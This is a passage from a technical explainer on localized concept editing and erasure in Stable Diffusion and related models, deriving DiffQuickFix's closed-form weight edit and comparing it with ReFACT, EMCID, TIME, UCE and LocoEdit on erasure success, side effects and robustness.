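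Updating a fact works the same way. Basu and colleagues paired "President of the United States" with "Joe Biden", the correct answer at the time. Such an edit gives the model no new visual knowledge and works here only because the U-Net has already learned what Biden looks like.

The output matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, about 0.5% of the text encoder and 0.06% of the text encoder and U-Net combined.

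The edit leaves the word embedding of "gogh" in the residual stream, and the layer now adds an output meant for "painting" to it. If the style still disappears, the attention output must affect the later layers more than the embedding does. This fits the conjecture that the first attention output has a much larger norm than the embedding, but both norms still need to be measured.

### Solving for the matrix

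For $N$ pairs of captions, the new matrix is the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W'\rVert^2$$

The sum on the left penalizes outputs that miss their targets. The term on the right penalizes changes to the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much those changes cost. Both terms are quadratic in $W$, so the minimum is where the derivative equals zero:

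$$2\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wk_i - v_i)\,k_i^\top + 2\lambda\,(W - W') = 0$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to the left gives

$$W\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N}k_ik_i^\top\Big) = \lambda W' + \sum_{i=1}^{N}v_ik_i^\top$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the formula for the edit:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_{i=1}^{N}v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N}k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

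The inverse exists whenever $\lambda$ is positive. No $k_ik_i^\top$ has a negative eigenvalue, so adding $\lambda I$ makes every eigenvalue of the sum positive.

The edit has a closed-form solution only because the output matrix acts linearly on $k$. If the target were the output of a later layer, the MLPs in between would make the problem nonlinear, and solving it would require gradient training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a family of closed-form edits that solve similar least-squares problems at various places in the model.

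With a single pair, the formula simplifies to

$$W = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,k^\top}{\lambda + \lVert k\rVert^2}$$

and the output for any input $x$ becomes

$$Wx = W'x + \frac{k\cdot x}{\lambda + \lVert k\rVert^2}\,(v - W'k)$$

This last equation shows that the edit shifts every output along the same line, from the old output for "Van Gogh" towards the output for "painting". How far an output moves depends on the dot product of $k$ and $x$, which measures how much the input overlaps with the one for "Van Gogh".

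### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers and that the original matrix leaves its input unchanged, so $W' = I$. Let $k = (1,0)$ for "Van Gogh", $v = (0,1)$ for "painting", and $\lambda = 0.1$. The formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0\\ 1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.09 & 0\\ 0.91 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

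| Input | Overlap with "Van Gogh" | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), "Van Gogh" itself | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.05, 1.35) |

The output for "Van Gogh" moves about 91% of the way to its target. $\lambda$ keeps it from moving all the way, and with $\lambda = 1$ it would move only halfway. The input (0, 1) is orthogonal to $k$, so its output doesn't change.

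The input (0.6, 0.8) shows how side effects arise. It might belong to another artist whom the edit was not meant to affect, yet its output loses almost all of its first component and its second becomes too large. A larger $\lambda$ would reduce this damage but also weaken the edit of "Van Gogh".

Adding a second pair, whose target is the original output for (0.6, 0.8), brings the edited output for that input to (0.53, 0.87), close to the original. But the output for (0, 1), which the first edit didn't change, now moves to (0.56, 0.44). With only two dimensions, protecting the output for one nearby input distorts the output for another. The real matrix has 768 dimensions, which leaves much more room, but the same problem arises when many inputs overlap. Basu and colleagues describe only pairs that change a concept, and use the $\lambda$ term to protect everything else.

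In the actual encoder, some overlap is unavoidable. Every token can attend to the start token, whose value is the same in all prompts, so every attention result may contain some of that value. Shared words increase the overlap. The $k$ for "Van Gogh" includes the value at "van", so the edit could shift a prompt about a delivery van slightly towards "painting". Generating a few pictures of vans before and after the edit would be an easy way to test this.

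The overlap also affects how well the edit works on its target. Basu and colleagues compute $k$ from a short caption, but users write longer prompts such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", where attention at "gogh" also averages over the earlier words. If this reduces the overlap from 1 to 0.8 in the example, the output moves 73% of the way instead of 91%.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes the same kind of mixing as a source of side effects. Its edit should in principle leave the embeddings of other concepts unchanged, but self-attention and position information alter those embeddings from prompt to prompt. The paper offers this as an explanation for small but consistent disturbances to other concepts.

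### Results for styles, objects and facts

Basu and colleagues tested the edit on five artists (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dali, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann), five objects (cat, grumpy cat, Nemo, R2D2 and Snoopy) and five facts. The facts were the presidents of the United States and Brazil, the US vice president, the British monarch and the captain of England's Test cricket team. After each edit, they generated pictures from prompts that named the concept and computed the CLIP-Score between the pictures and the concept's name, where a lower score is better for a removal.

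The same edit to the output matrix of a self-attention layer in the text encoder gave the intended result only at layer 0, the causal one. There, it replaced R2D2 with a generic robot. After edits at layers 1 to 11, the scores stayed high and the example pictures looked much like those of the unedited model.

This edit is the closest Basu and colleagues come to a test of necessity. Tracing had shown that a clean output from the first self-attention layer could restore an attribute. The edit shows that a wrong output from that layer can remove the attribute, even when the prompt contains the correct word and all later layers are intact. The failed edits at layers 1 to 11 are harder to interpret, because changing one term that late in the residual stream may not be enough to alter the concept.

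For the larger tests, they report these average scores:

| Edit | Pictures compared with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The outdated answer | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Facts | The correct answer | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 50 artists' styles at once | The artist's name | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Before the fact edits, the outdated answer scored 0.06 higher than the correct one, and afterwards it scored 0.06 lower. This is strong evidence that the pictures changed in the intended way, because damaging them would not raise the correct answer's score. But five facts is a small sample, and two of them had no clear outdated answer. The original model drew a mix of US politicians for the vice president and a random English cricketer for the cricket captain.

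Scores for removed styles are more ambiguous, because a ruined picture would also match the artist's name poorly. It is also unclear what score would mean complete removal. In the tests on facts, pictures scored 0.22 or 0.23 even against an answer they did not show. The score of 0.21 for the 50 artists therefore suggests that little of their styles remained, although scores for painters' and politicians' names may not be comparable.

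The same method can edit many concepts at once. Each concept adds a pair to the sums in the formula, and solving for the matrix once is still enough. Basu and colleagues removed all ten styles and objects this way, with scores similar to those for ten separate edits. The 768 input dimensions in principle allow 768 independent pairs, so 50 artists is far from that limit, though the practical limit is probably lower because the inputs overlap.

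Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) later tested DiffQuickFix independently in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. They used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 51 styles with 20 objects and uses an image classifier to check what each picture contains. The base model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on the benchmark's pictures.

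After style edits, the classifier no longer recognized the target style in 96.4% of the pictures that should have shown it, and still correctly identified 93.9% of the pictures in other styles. For object edits, the figures were 94.0% and 98.4%. Of the six training-based methods compared, only one removed styles as reliably, and none removed objects as reliably. UCE, a closed-form edit of the U-Net's cross-attention weights, removed slightly more of both (98.4% and 94.3%), but the classifier then correctly identified only 60.2% of the pictures in other styles and 39.4% of the pictures of other objects.

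### How much faster it is

In a chart by Basu and colleagues, DiffQuickFix takes about 1 second per concept, compared with about 6 minutes for Concept-Ablation and 6.5 minutes for Concept-Erasure, two methods that fine-tune the U-Net. These times make DiffQuickFix about 360 to 390 times faster, although Basu and colleagues claim a 1,000-fold speedup over fine-tuning. That speedup would require an edit to take less than 0.4 seconds, which is possible, since they say elsewhere that an edit takes under a second.

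The difference between 400 and 1,000 hardly matters for most purposes, because either way someone can try an edit and then try again with a different target in less time than one round of fine-tuning. DiffQuickFix also needs little memory. Lee and colleagues measured 1.6 GB for it and between 9 and 29 GB for the six training-based methods they compared it with.

CLIP-Scores after the edit were comparable to those of the two fine-tuning methods, so the edit was faster without being obviously worse at removing its target.

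### Damage to other concepts

To check for side effects, Basu and colleagues removed one of the ten styles and objects, then generated pictures of the other nine. These pictures scored essentially the same as the unedited model's. In their examples, a model without Van Gogh's style could still generate pictures in Monet's style.

The edit acts on the first layer, where the encoder has done little more than look up the words. Overlap between concepts there probably depends more on shared words than on shared meaning. Van Gogh and Monet are close in meaning, but their names have no word in common.

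The same list includes a harder case, "cat" and "grumpy cat", which end in the same token, so removing one should also affect the other. The published scores appear to average over all nine remaining concepts, which would make a large drop in one easy to miss. The test also covered only models with a single edit, so it doesn't show how 10 or 50 edits at once affect other concepts.

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* later ran a test with 320 prompts unrelated to the edited concepts, made by combining 80 common objects with four locations. The average CLIP-Score, multiplied here by 100, was 30.04 for the original model, 29.61 after a style edit with DiffQuickFix and 29.32 after an object edit.

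These losses, about 1.4% and 2.4%, are small compared with the 8-point drop on the same scale when Basu and colleagues removed the 50 artists. But they seem to reflect a slight effect on many prompts rather than a large effect on a few. Even if the edited object was one of the 80, such as the cat, only four prompts would mention it, and each would have to lose almost twice the average score to account for the whole loss.

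Removing broader concepts does more damage to the model. When Lee and colleagues used DiffQuickFix to stop Stable Diffusion from generating nudity, the share of pictures with nudity on one set of test prompts fell from 24.8% to 7.1%. But the CLIP-Score on 1,000 ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. This 12% loss is at least five times as large as the losses from the style and object edits, although those were measured on different captions. On a set of 10,000 captions, the score fell from 0.315 to 0.289.

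Lee and colleagues give two reasons. First, nudity is more abstract than a style or an object, since posture and context can imply it without any particular word. Second, the encoder's early layers handle basic features that many concepts share, so changing them disturbs unrelated prompts. The formula suggests a third reason, which is that a concept people can express in many ways may need many caption pairs, and each pair changes the output for another direction of input.

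That paper's own method, HiRM, trains only the first block's weights, until the encoder's final vectors for the unwanted concept point in a different direction. This requires gradient training because many nonlinear layers separate the first block from those vectors. The better of HiRM's two versions for nudity kept the score on the 10,000 captions at 0.306. On styles and objects, HiRM did about as well as DiffQuickFix, so the extra training seems to help mainly with broad concepts.

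The choice of target also affects how well other concepts are preserved. In the single-pair formula, $v - W'k$ determines the direction in which every overlapping concept moves, and a more distant target shifts them all further. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that mapping an unwanted concept to a fixed generic one is a poor strategy because it ignores the effect on other concepts. They preserved other concepts better by choosing a suitable target for each concept they erased. They used a different erasure method, but "painting" is the kind of generic target they warn about.

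A nearby target also has a drawback. In the two-dimensional example, replacing the target (0, 1) with (0.8, 0.6) would cut the unwanted shift of (0.6, 0.8) by more than half. But the new output for "Van Gogh" would keep most of its original first component, so the pictures might still show some of his style.

### Prompts that avoid the edit

The formula explains why the Van Gogh edit barely affects the prompt "Starry night painting". The edit changes an output only to the extent that the input overlaps with $k$, and this prompt contains neither "van" nor "gogh". The encoder therefore encodes the words almost as before, and the U-Net still associates them with the painting.

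Similarly, after Basu and colleagues mapped the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared when prompts referred to the scenery of Paris. The word "Paris" is apparently enough to make the U-Net generate it.

They expected that editing several phrases together would handle such exceptions. One could add a pair that maps "Starry Night" to "painting". But someone has to think of each phrase in advance, and some phrases have other legitimate uses. Mapping "Paris" to another city would remove the tower, but also the rest of Paris.

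The edit usually still worked when the prompt misspelled Van Gogh's name or described him without naming him. A misspelling may still share tokens with the name, but the formula gives little reason for the edit to affect a description that shares none. Perhaps the original model rarely produces Van Gogh's style from such descriptions anyway. Comparing success rates before and after the edit would settle this, but the published evidence is a few example pictures.

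Fine-tuned models have the same weakness. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that methods that fine-tune a model to avoid a concept still depend on the prompts used for the edit, and that related prompts worded differently can bring the concept back.

These failures and the intact Monet pictures may both occur because the edit depends on particular words. Such an edit does little harm to concepts with other names, but it also misses other names for the concept it should remove.

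### Removed or harder to reach

DiffQuickFix leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged, so given the same text vectors and starting noise, the edited system would produce the same Van Gogh picture as the original. How easily a prompt can still produce the style is an open question. Basu and colleagues note that anyone with access to the weights could train the text encoder to produce the style again.

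In the two-dimensional example, the edit makes the old output harder to reach but doesn't remove it. "Van Gogh" no longer produces (1, 0), but the input (11, −10) does. That input is about 15 times as long as the original one, and perhaps no real prompt would produce anything like it. A smaller $\lambda$ would require an even longer input. Even if the old output were impossible, the model could still produce the picture through other tokens or later layers.

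In tests by Lee and colleagues, DiffQuickFix made nudity much rarer on ordinary prompts but gave limited protection against prompts that an algorithm had optimized to bring it back. On a standard set of prompts, the edit cut the rate of nudity from 17.8% to 2.0%. On the optimized prompts, the rate was 53.5%, compared with 78.2% for the unedited model.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) study this distinction more generally. They distinguish "guidance-based avoidance", in which a model steers away from a concept it can still draw, from "destruction-based removal", in which the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept at all. They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then looked for traces of the erased concepts in several ways.

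The seven methods did not include DiffQuickFix. The most similar one was UCE, which edits cross-attention weights in closed form. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept, for UCE, another cross-attention method, and two methods that change the U-Net more aggressively.

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, optimized inputs | Unrelated concepts |
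|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |

All four methods appear successful with ordinary prompts, but optimized inputs could still recover most of the concept after editing with UCE or ESD-x. The other two methods resisted these inputs much better, but they considerably damaged unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues found that even the more robust methods could fail a different test. STEREO, for example, sometimes reproduced the erased concept when completing a picture that the original model had begun.

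DiffQuickFix is clearly an avoidance method under this classification, because it changes only the guidance that the U-Net receives. Its mild side effects are consistent with the trade-off in the table.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts by looking for the erased concepts inside the U-Net. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. They found features that responded to a concept in the original model but only weakly after erasure. Then they added the corresponding directions to the edited model's activations while it generated a picture, without changing its weights or the prompt.

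After UCE had erased the concepts, this brought bicycles back in all the test pictures and cats in 76%, according to an automatic detector, whereas random directions brought back neither. Seurat's style returned in 78% of the pictures, but Van Gogh's returned in only 15% and Monet's in none. Some of the pictures that counted as successes showed only textures or parts of the object.

Shi and colleagues caution that the directions come from the original model and carry information about the concept, so a bicycle that reappears may partly reflect the intervention as well as what the edited model retains. A failure to bring the concept back doesn't prove that it is gone, since another direction or a stronger intervention might have worked. The low figures for Van Gogh and Monet are therefore weak evidence that erasure removes styles more completely than objects.

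For DiffQuickFix, such an audit of the U-Net would be largely redundant, because the network is unchanged and can still draw the concept. It would be more useful to make the text encoder's redirection cover more wordings. *TEA* (2026) also leaves the image generator frozen, but it trains the text encoder against an adversary until the vectors for prompts about the unwanted concept resemble those for harmless prompts. Its training includes a separate term to preserve unrelated content, which training only on the unwanted prompts could damage.

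Making a concept hard to reach may be enough for a company that runs an image generator on its own servers, because it can keep users from accessing the weights and can also filter prompts. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can undo the edit by restoring the original output matrix.

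## Does tracing show where to edit?

Tracing does not always show where to edit. It seems to have done so for Basu and colleagues, who found one causal layer in the text encoder and changed concepts by editing it with DiffQuickFix. But tracing did not predict the best layer to edit in language models, and other methods edit Stable Diffusion successfully in layers that tracing marked as non-causal.

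### One kind of edit at 12 layers

Basu and colleagues applied the same edit to each self-attention layer of the text encoder, and their comparison is the best evidence for the rule. The edit removed concepts at layer 0 and failed at layers 1 to 11, so the choice of self-attention layer matters for this edit.

The comparison leaves out the 12 MLPs, so it covers only half of the encoder's 24 layers. It also changes only one layer at a time. Changing several later layers together might work, even though changing any one of them doesn't.

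It also doesn't include settings tuned for each layer. The penalty on changing the weights, $\lambda$, could matter because its effect depends on the size of the input $k$ to the edited matrix. For $\lambda = 0.1$, an edit with a single pair of captions moves the output 91% of the way to its target if $\lVert k\rVert^2$ is 1, but only 50% if it is 0.1. The same $\lambda$ could therefore produce edits of different strengths at different layers.

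### The test on language models

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested the rule on GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, using 652 facts the model could already complete. For each fact, the study compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer.

The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that came back after restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. For the edits, the study used ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues had based on their own tracing results. ROME rewrites one matrix in a single MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The study applied it at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

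$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88.

Contrary to the rule, edits did not work best where the tracing effect was largest. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. Across all facts and layers, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in rewrite scores. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

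The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because much of the variation is probably just the gap between the last layer and the others. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was not much more useful when the study tested the edits on paraphrased prompts, where scores had more room to vary. There, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

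The study also tested editing tasks that were closer to tracing, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and "fact forcing", which changes the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite noise on the subject. Across four editing methods and five tasks, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained. The largest gain was for fact forcing, the task most like tracing.

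The study also tested whether tracing fails as a guide only when a fact is spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of it. This check is especially relevant to CLIP. Among the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing still added only 0.2 points with ROME. Repeating the main analysis with GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, or a different localization method did not change the conclusion either.

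The study concluded that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, which is different from showing where to edit it. An edit at another layer may override what the model has gathered elsewhere. In the study's words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The study still credits tracing with showing that the last subject token matters, and ROME also works best at that token.

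These results don't establish whether tracing shows where to edit in image generators. The study covered two language models and simple facts, and it mainly tested whether tracing can predict the best layer to edit for each fact. Basu and colleagues found the same causal layer in the text encoder for every attribute, so the question there is whether editing that layer works better than editing the others.

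### Edits to the text encoder's MLPs

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a place that tracing had marked as non-causal. It changes the second matrix of one MLP, at layer 7 or 9 depending on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues chose MLPs because of earlier work on language models, including tracing by Meng and colleagues.

Like DiffQuickFix, ReFACT takes its input from the last subject token and writes the change into the matrix with a formula. DiffQuickFix takes its target from the same layer's output for another caption, while ReFACT searches for a target by gradient descent. To turn "The President of the United States" into Joe Biden, ReFACT looks for an MLP output at "States" that brings the encoder's final end-token vector close to the one for "Joe Biden" and away from those for "Donald Trump" and unrelated captions.

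Arad and colleagues tested every MLP in layers 0 to 10 on two small validation sets. One came from RoAD, their own benchmark of edits to roles and appearances, and the other from TIMED, a benchmark of default assumptions such as the color of roses. The quality score below is the geometric mean of two success rates, one for changing related prompts and one for leaving unrelated prompts alone.

| Measure, over the 11 MLP layers | RoAD | TIMED |
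|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt gave the new concept | 99.6–100% | 91–99% |
| Quality score | 0.88–0.96 | 0.76–0.82 |

The edit worked at all 11 layers. The RoAD validation set has only 10 edits, so the exact ranking of the layers is unreliable, but nothing suggests that the encoder can be edited in only one place. The best layer may also depend on the concept, since edits to facial expressions, unlike most others, worked better in the lower layers.

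In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) spread their edits over several MLPs with a method called EMCID. They also search for a target for each concept, but they try to match the U-Net's noise predictions for the desired concept as well as the end-token vector. They then use a formula to combine the targets for all the concepts and update the MLPs one after another.

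Xiong and colleagues chose which MLPs to edit by testing every continuous range of layers on 100 edits. Wider ranges changed the intended concepts more reliably but did more damage to others. The best compromise was layers 0 to 10, but the team used only layers 7 to 10 for artists' styles, which were easier to erase. They left out layer 11 because no self-attention layer follows its MLP, so a change there at the subject cannot reach the end token.

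EMCID could edit 300 object categories at once and erase 1,000 artists' styles with little effect on ordinary captions. In another test, it corrected 140 names that Stable Diffusion misunderstood, such as "snowbird", a name for the junco. The average CLIP-Score on ordinary captions, multiplied by 100, fell only from 26.6 to 26.2. These sets of edits are much larger than the 50 styles that Basu and colleagues removed together.

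### Edits to cross-attention

Most of the U-Net's cross-attention layers were also non-causal in the tracing results, yet they are a common place to edit. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced the first such method, TIME, which changes the key and value matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers using almost the same formula as DiffQuickFix.

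Suppose someone wants roses to be blue by default. TIME encodes "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses" and pairs the words they share. Because "roses" comes after "blue" in the second prompt, its vector includes information about the color. The edit changes the matrices so that the vector for "roses" in the first prompt produces nearly the same keys and values as the vector for "roses" in the second.

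The edit took about 0.4 seconds. On the 104 test edits in TIMED, 88% of the pictures from the edited prompts showed the new attribute, compared with 11% before. So did 69% of the pictures from related prompts, but the share of correct pictures from unrelated prompts fell from 90% to 68%.

UCE, the method in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), also uses a formula to rewrite cross-attention weights, and takes less than a minute. The next table compares the four methods on RoAD. The figures for TIME come from Arad and colleagues, and the others come from Xiong and colleagues.

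| Method | Where it edits | Edited prompts changed | Related prompts changed | Unrelated prompts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFACT | One text-encoder MLP | 93% | 86% | 96% |
| EMCID | Several text-encoder MLPs | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 78% | 69% | 92% |
| TIME | Cross-attention | 52% | 43% | 75% |

The MLP edits did better here, but the table doesn't show that MLPs are a better place to edit, because the MLP methods, ReFACT and EMCID, also search for their targets, while TIME and UCE do not. RoAD puts TIME at a further disadvantage. TIME is designed for old and new prompts that share words, but many RoAD edits replace one thing with something entirely different, so Arad and colleagues had to adapt TIME.

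Other tests produced different rankings. UCE ruined the model when Xiong and colleagues used it to correct the 140 misunderstood names, cutting the CLIP-Score on ordinary captions from 26.6 to 12.7. But UCE removed nudity from 65% of the pictures that had shown it, which EMCID could not do. The two methods balanced the number of men and women in pictures of 37 professions about equally well.

The success of TIME and UCE is compatible with the tracing results because tracing restored one cross-attention layer at a time, while these methods change all 16 together.

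### LocoEdit

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* presents LocoEdit, an editing method that changes the key and value matrices only in the cross-attention layers that the prompt-swap test identifies. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, these are two of the 16 cross-attention layers.

Judged by CLIP-Scores, LocoEdit was about as good as DiffQuickFix at removing styles, better at updating facts and slightly worse at changing objects, where the score dropped less. The paper attributes the smaller drop to LocoEdit's tendency to remove an object's trademarked features and leave the rest. On 320 unrelated prompts, LocoEdit lowered the average score slightly less, from 30.04 to 29.99 after a style edit and to 29.40 after an object edit, compared with 29.61 and 29.32 for DiffQuickFix.

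DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit gave similar results, although they are based on different localization tests in different networks. DiffQuickFix's success therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was in the text encoder, because LocoEdit's success would be equally good evidence that it was in the U-Net.

LocoEdit is nevertheless encouraging for localization in general. In example pictures of objects and facts, editing the two selected layers worked better than editing all 16, which sometimes gave the wrong result. This is probably because the prompt swap used to select the layers does nearly the same thing as the edit. The swap gives two layers the text vectors for "a painting", while the edit changes those layers so that the vector for "Van Gogh" produces roughly the keys and values that "a painting" would have produced. If the swap works on a pair of layers, the edit should therefore usually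 work there too.

The language-model results fit this pattern, though weakly, since tracing was most informative about fact forcing, the editing task that most resembled it.

### How an edit can work away from the traced layer

The information in a prompt has to pass through the whole text encoder and then cross-attention to affect the picture. An edit can therefore succeed by redirecting this information at one point along the route, even if the model stores what Van Gogh's paintings or Joe Biden look like elsewhere.

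Within the text encoder, DiffQuickFix fails at self-attention layers 1 to 11, while ReFACT works at MLPs in almost all the same blocks. The difference could come from the type of layer or from how the two methods choose their targets.

Suppose the vector for "gogh" late in the encoder is (10, 0), and the corresponding vector for "painting" is (0, 10). One layer contributes (1, 0) to the "gogh" vector, and everything else contributes (9, 0). An edit can copy the layer's normal output for "painting", which is (0, 1), or search for an output that makes the total (0, 10).

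| Edit | Layer's output | Total | Cosine similarity to "painting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 |
| Copied target | (0, 1) | (9, 1) | 0.11 |
| Searched target | (−9, 10) | (0, 10) | 1 |

The copied target barely changes the total, because the other layers still supply most of the information about Van Gogh. The searched target cancels and replaces their contribution, but the layer has to produce an output more than 13 times as long as usual to do this, which it would never do on an ordinary prompt. Tracing can't detect this possibility, because it only restores the layer's outputs from a clean run.

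The numbers are invented, and this explanation is an inference from how the methods work. An easy test would be to give DiffQuickFix a ReFACT-style search and apply it to self-attention layers 1 to 11. If the edits then worked, the targets would have caused the earlier failures. Otherwise, the type of layer would be a more likely explanation.

Even when edits work at several places in the model, they can have different side effects. When Arad and colleagues edited the model to show a celebrity wearing glasses, ReFACT changed the whole face, whereas TIME preserved it better. Editing other layers of the text encoder helped only slightly or not at all. Editing the words "Vincent van Gogh" with EMCID left *The Starry Night* intact until Xiong and colleagues erased the painting's title as well. DiffQuickFix has the same weakness, even though it edits a different kind of layer.

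### What tracing got right

Tracing was still useful to Basu and colleagues because it narrowed 24 possible layers to one, and the edit worked there. The edit failed at the other 11 self-attention layers, so someone choosing a self-attention layer at random would have had a one in 12 chance of finding the right one.

The traced layer also allows an unusually simple edit. Because a normal output from that layer is enough to change the concept, DiffQuickFix can take its target output from another caption and finish in about a second. ReFACT takes up to two minutes, and EMCID's search takes up to 92 seconds per concept. Tracing may therefore be a good guide to where copying an output will work, even if it poorly predicts where edits in general can work.

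The edit's success is weaker evidence about where knowledge is stored, because the edit is nearly tracing in reverse. Both show that later layers depend heavily on the first self-attention layer's output, and both would give the same results whether that layer stored the appearance of Van Gogh's paintings or only passed on his name.

Researchers can also choose a layer without tracing. Arad and colleagues tried their edit at each MLP on a validation set. For an edit that takes a second, this search could take less compute than tracing, and it directly measures how well the edit works at each layer.

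### Three different claims

Much of the confusion comes from the word "localized", which can refer to any of three claims. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about a layer | Suitable test | Example from Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| It contains information about an attribute | Read the information out of its activations | Toker and colleagues generated recognizable animals from intermediate text-encoder layers |
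| Its activations affect the attribute | Replace them and look at the picture | Restoring the first self-attention layer brought the attribute back |
| Changing its weights can change the attribute | Edit them and check both the target and other concepts | ReFACT worked at 11 different MLPs |

A layer can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. An activation may contain information that the rest of the model doesn't use. A layer may have a strong effect but be hard to edit without harming other concepts. An edit may also succeed in a layer that normally contributes little, as in the example with the searched target.

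The claim that a layer is the best place to edit is stronger than all three, because it requires comparing that layer with other places under the same conditions. Neither Arad and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues compared their method with DiffQuickFix, and the methods differ not only in where they edit but also in their targets, running times and number of weights changed. A fair test would apply one editing method to each of the 24 text-encoder layers, tune it separately for each, limit the size of the weight change, and compare the results with the layers' average tracing scores. It should use copied targets in one run and searched targets in another, because tracing might predict the best layer only for copied targets.

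## Does the pattern hold in other image generators?

The contrast between the two networks holds in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in SD-XL or DeepFloyd. These are the only other U-Net models covered here in which researchers repeated the trace. Researchers did not repeat it in any of the studies of transformer-based generators described below.

| Model | Text encoder | Attention in the encoder | Causal states in the encoder | Causal states in the U-Net |
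|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One CLIP encoder | One-way | One | Many |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One larger CLIP encoder | One-way | One | Many |
| SD-XL | Two CLIP-type encoders | One-way | No single state | About 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | Two-way | No single state | No strong state |

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports the SD-XL and DeepFloyd results, supporting them with a few example pictures and a chart of CLIP-Scores by layer for each network. The paper does not give the number of captions or the score at which a layer counts as causal.

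### Stable Diffusion 2.1

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a larger CLIP model with 46 layers instead of 24. When Basu and colleagues restored its first self-attention layer at the last subject token, the pictures matched their captions again. Restoring self-attention layers 3 and 9 did not have this effect.

These results are example pictures without scores, and they cover three of the 46 layers and no MLPs. They are good evidence that the first layer still works in a larger encoder, but weak evidence that no other layer does. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found that causal states in the U-Net were densely distributed, much as in version 1.4.

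The edit transferred less reliably to Stable Diffusion 2.1. DiffQuickFix removed Van Gogh, Monet and R2D2 from the model in the first examples, but Basu, Rezaei and colleagues later found that it sometimes failed, mainly when updating facts.

### SD-XL's U-Net

SD-XL is a larger successor to these models. Its U-Net appears to have 227 layers, based on axis labels on the conference poster for *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, so 5% would be about 11 layers. The total of 227 fits the network's design, which has 70 layers each of self-attention, cross-attention and feedforward, plus 17 ResNet layers.

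The paper is inconsistent about how large the change is. Its main text calls the distribution "extremely sparse", while a caption in the appendix calls it slightly sparse compared with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Some of the change may come from the number of cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 and SD-XL has 70, so each layer in SD-XL probably contributes a smaller share of the prompt's influence. Restoring four or five neighbouring layers together in SD-XL would be a closer match to restoring one in the older model.

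It would also help to know how many of the 11 were ResNet layers, which have a built-in advantage in this test.

### Two encoders in SD-XL

SD-XL runs every prompt through two text encoders and joins their outputs. Each token's vector has 768 numbers from the smaller encoder, $c^{A}$, and 1,280 from the larger one, $c^{B}$. A cross-attention layer turns the joined vector into a key by multiplying it by a matrix, which splits into two parts:

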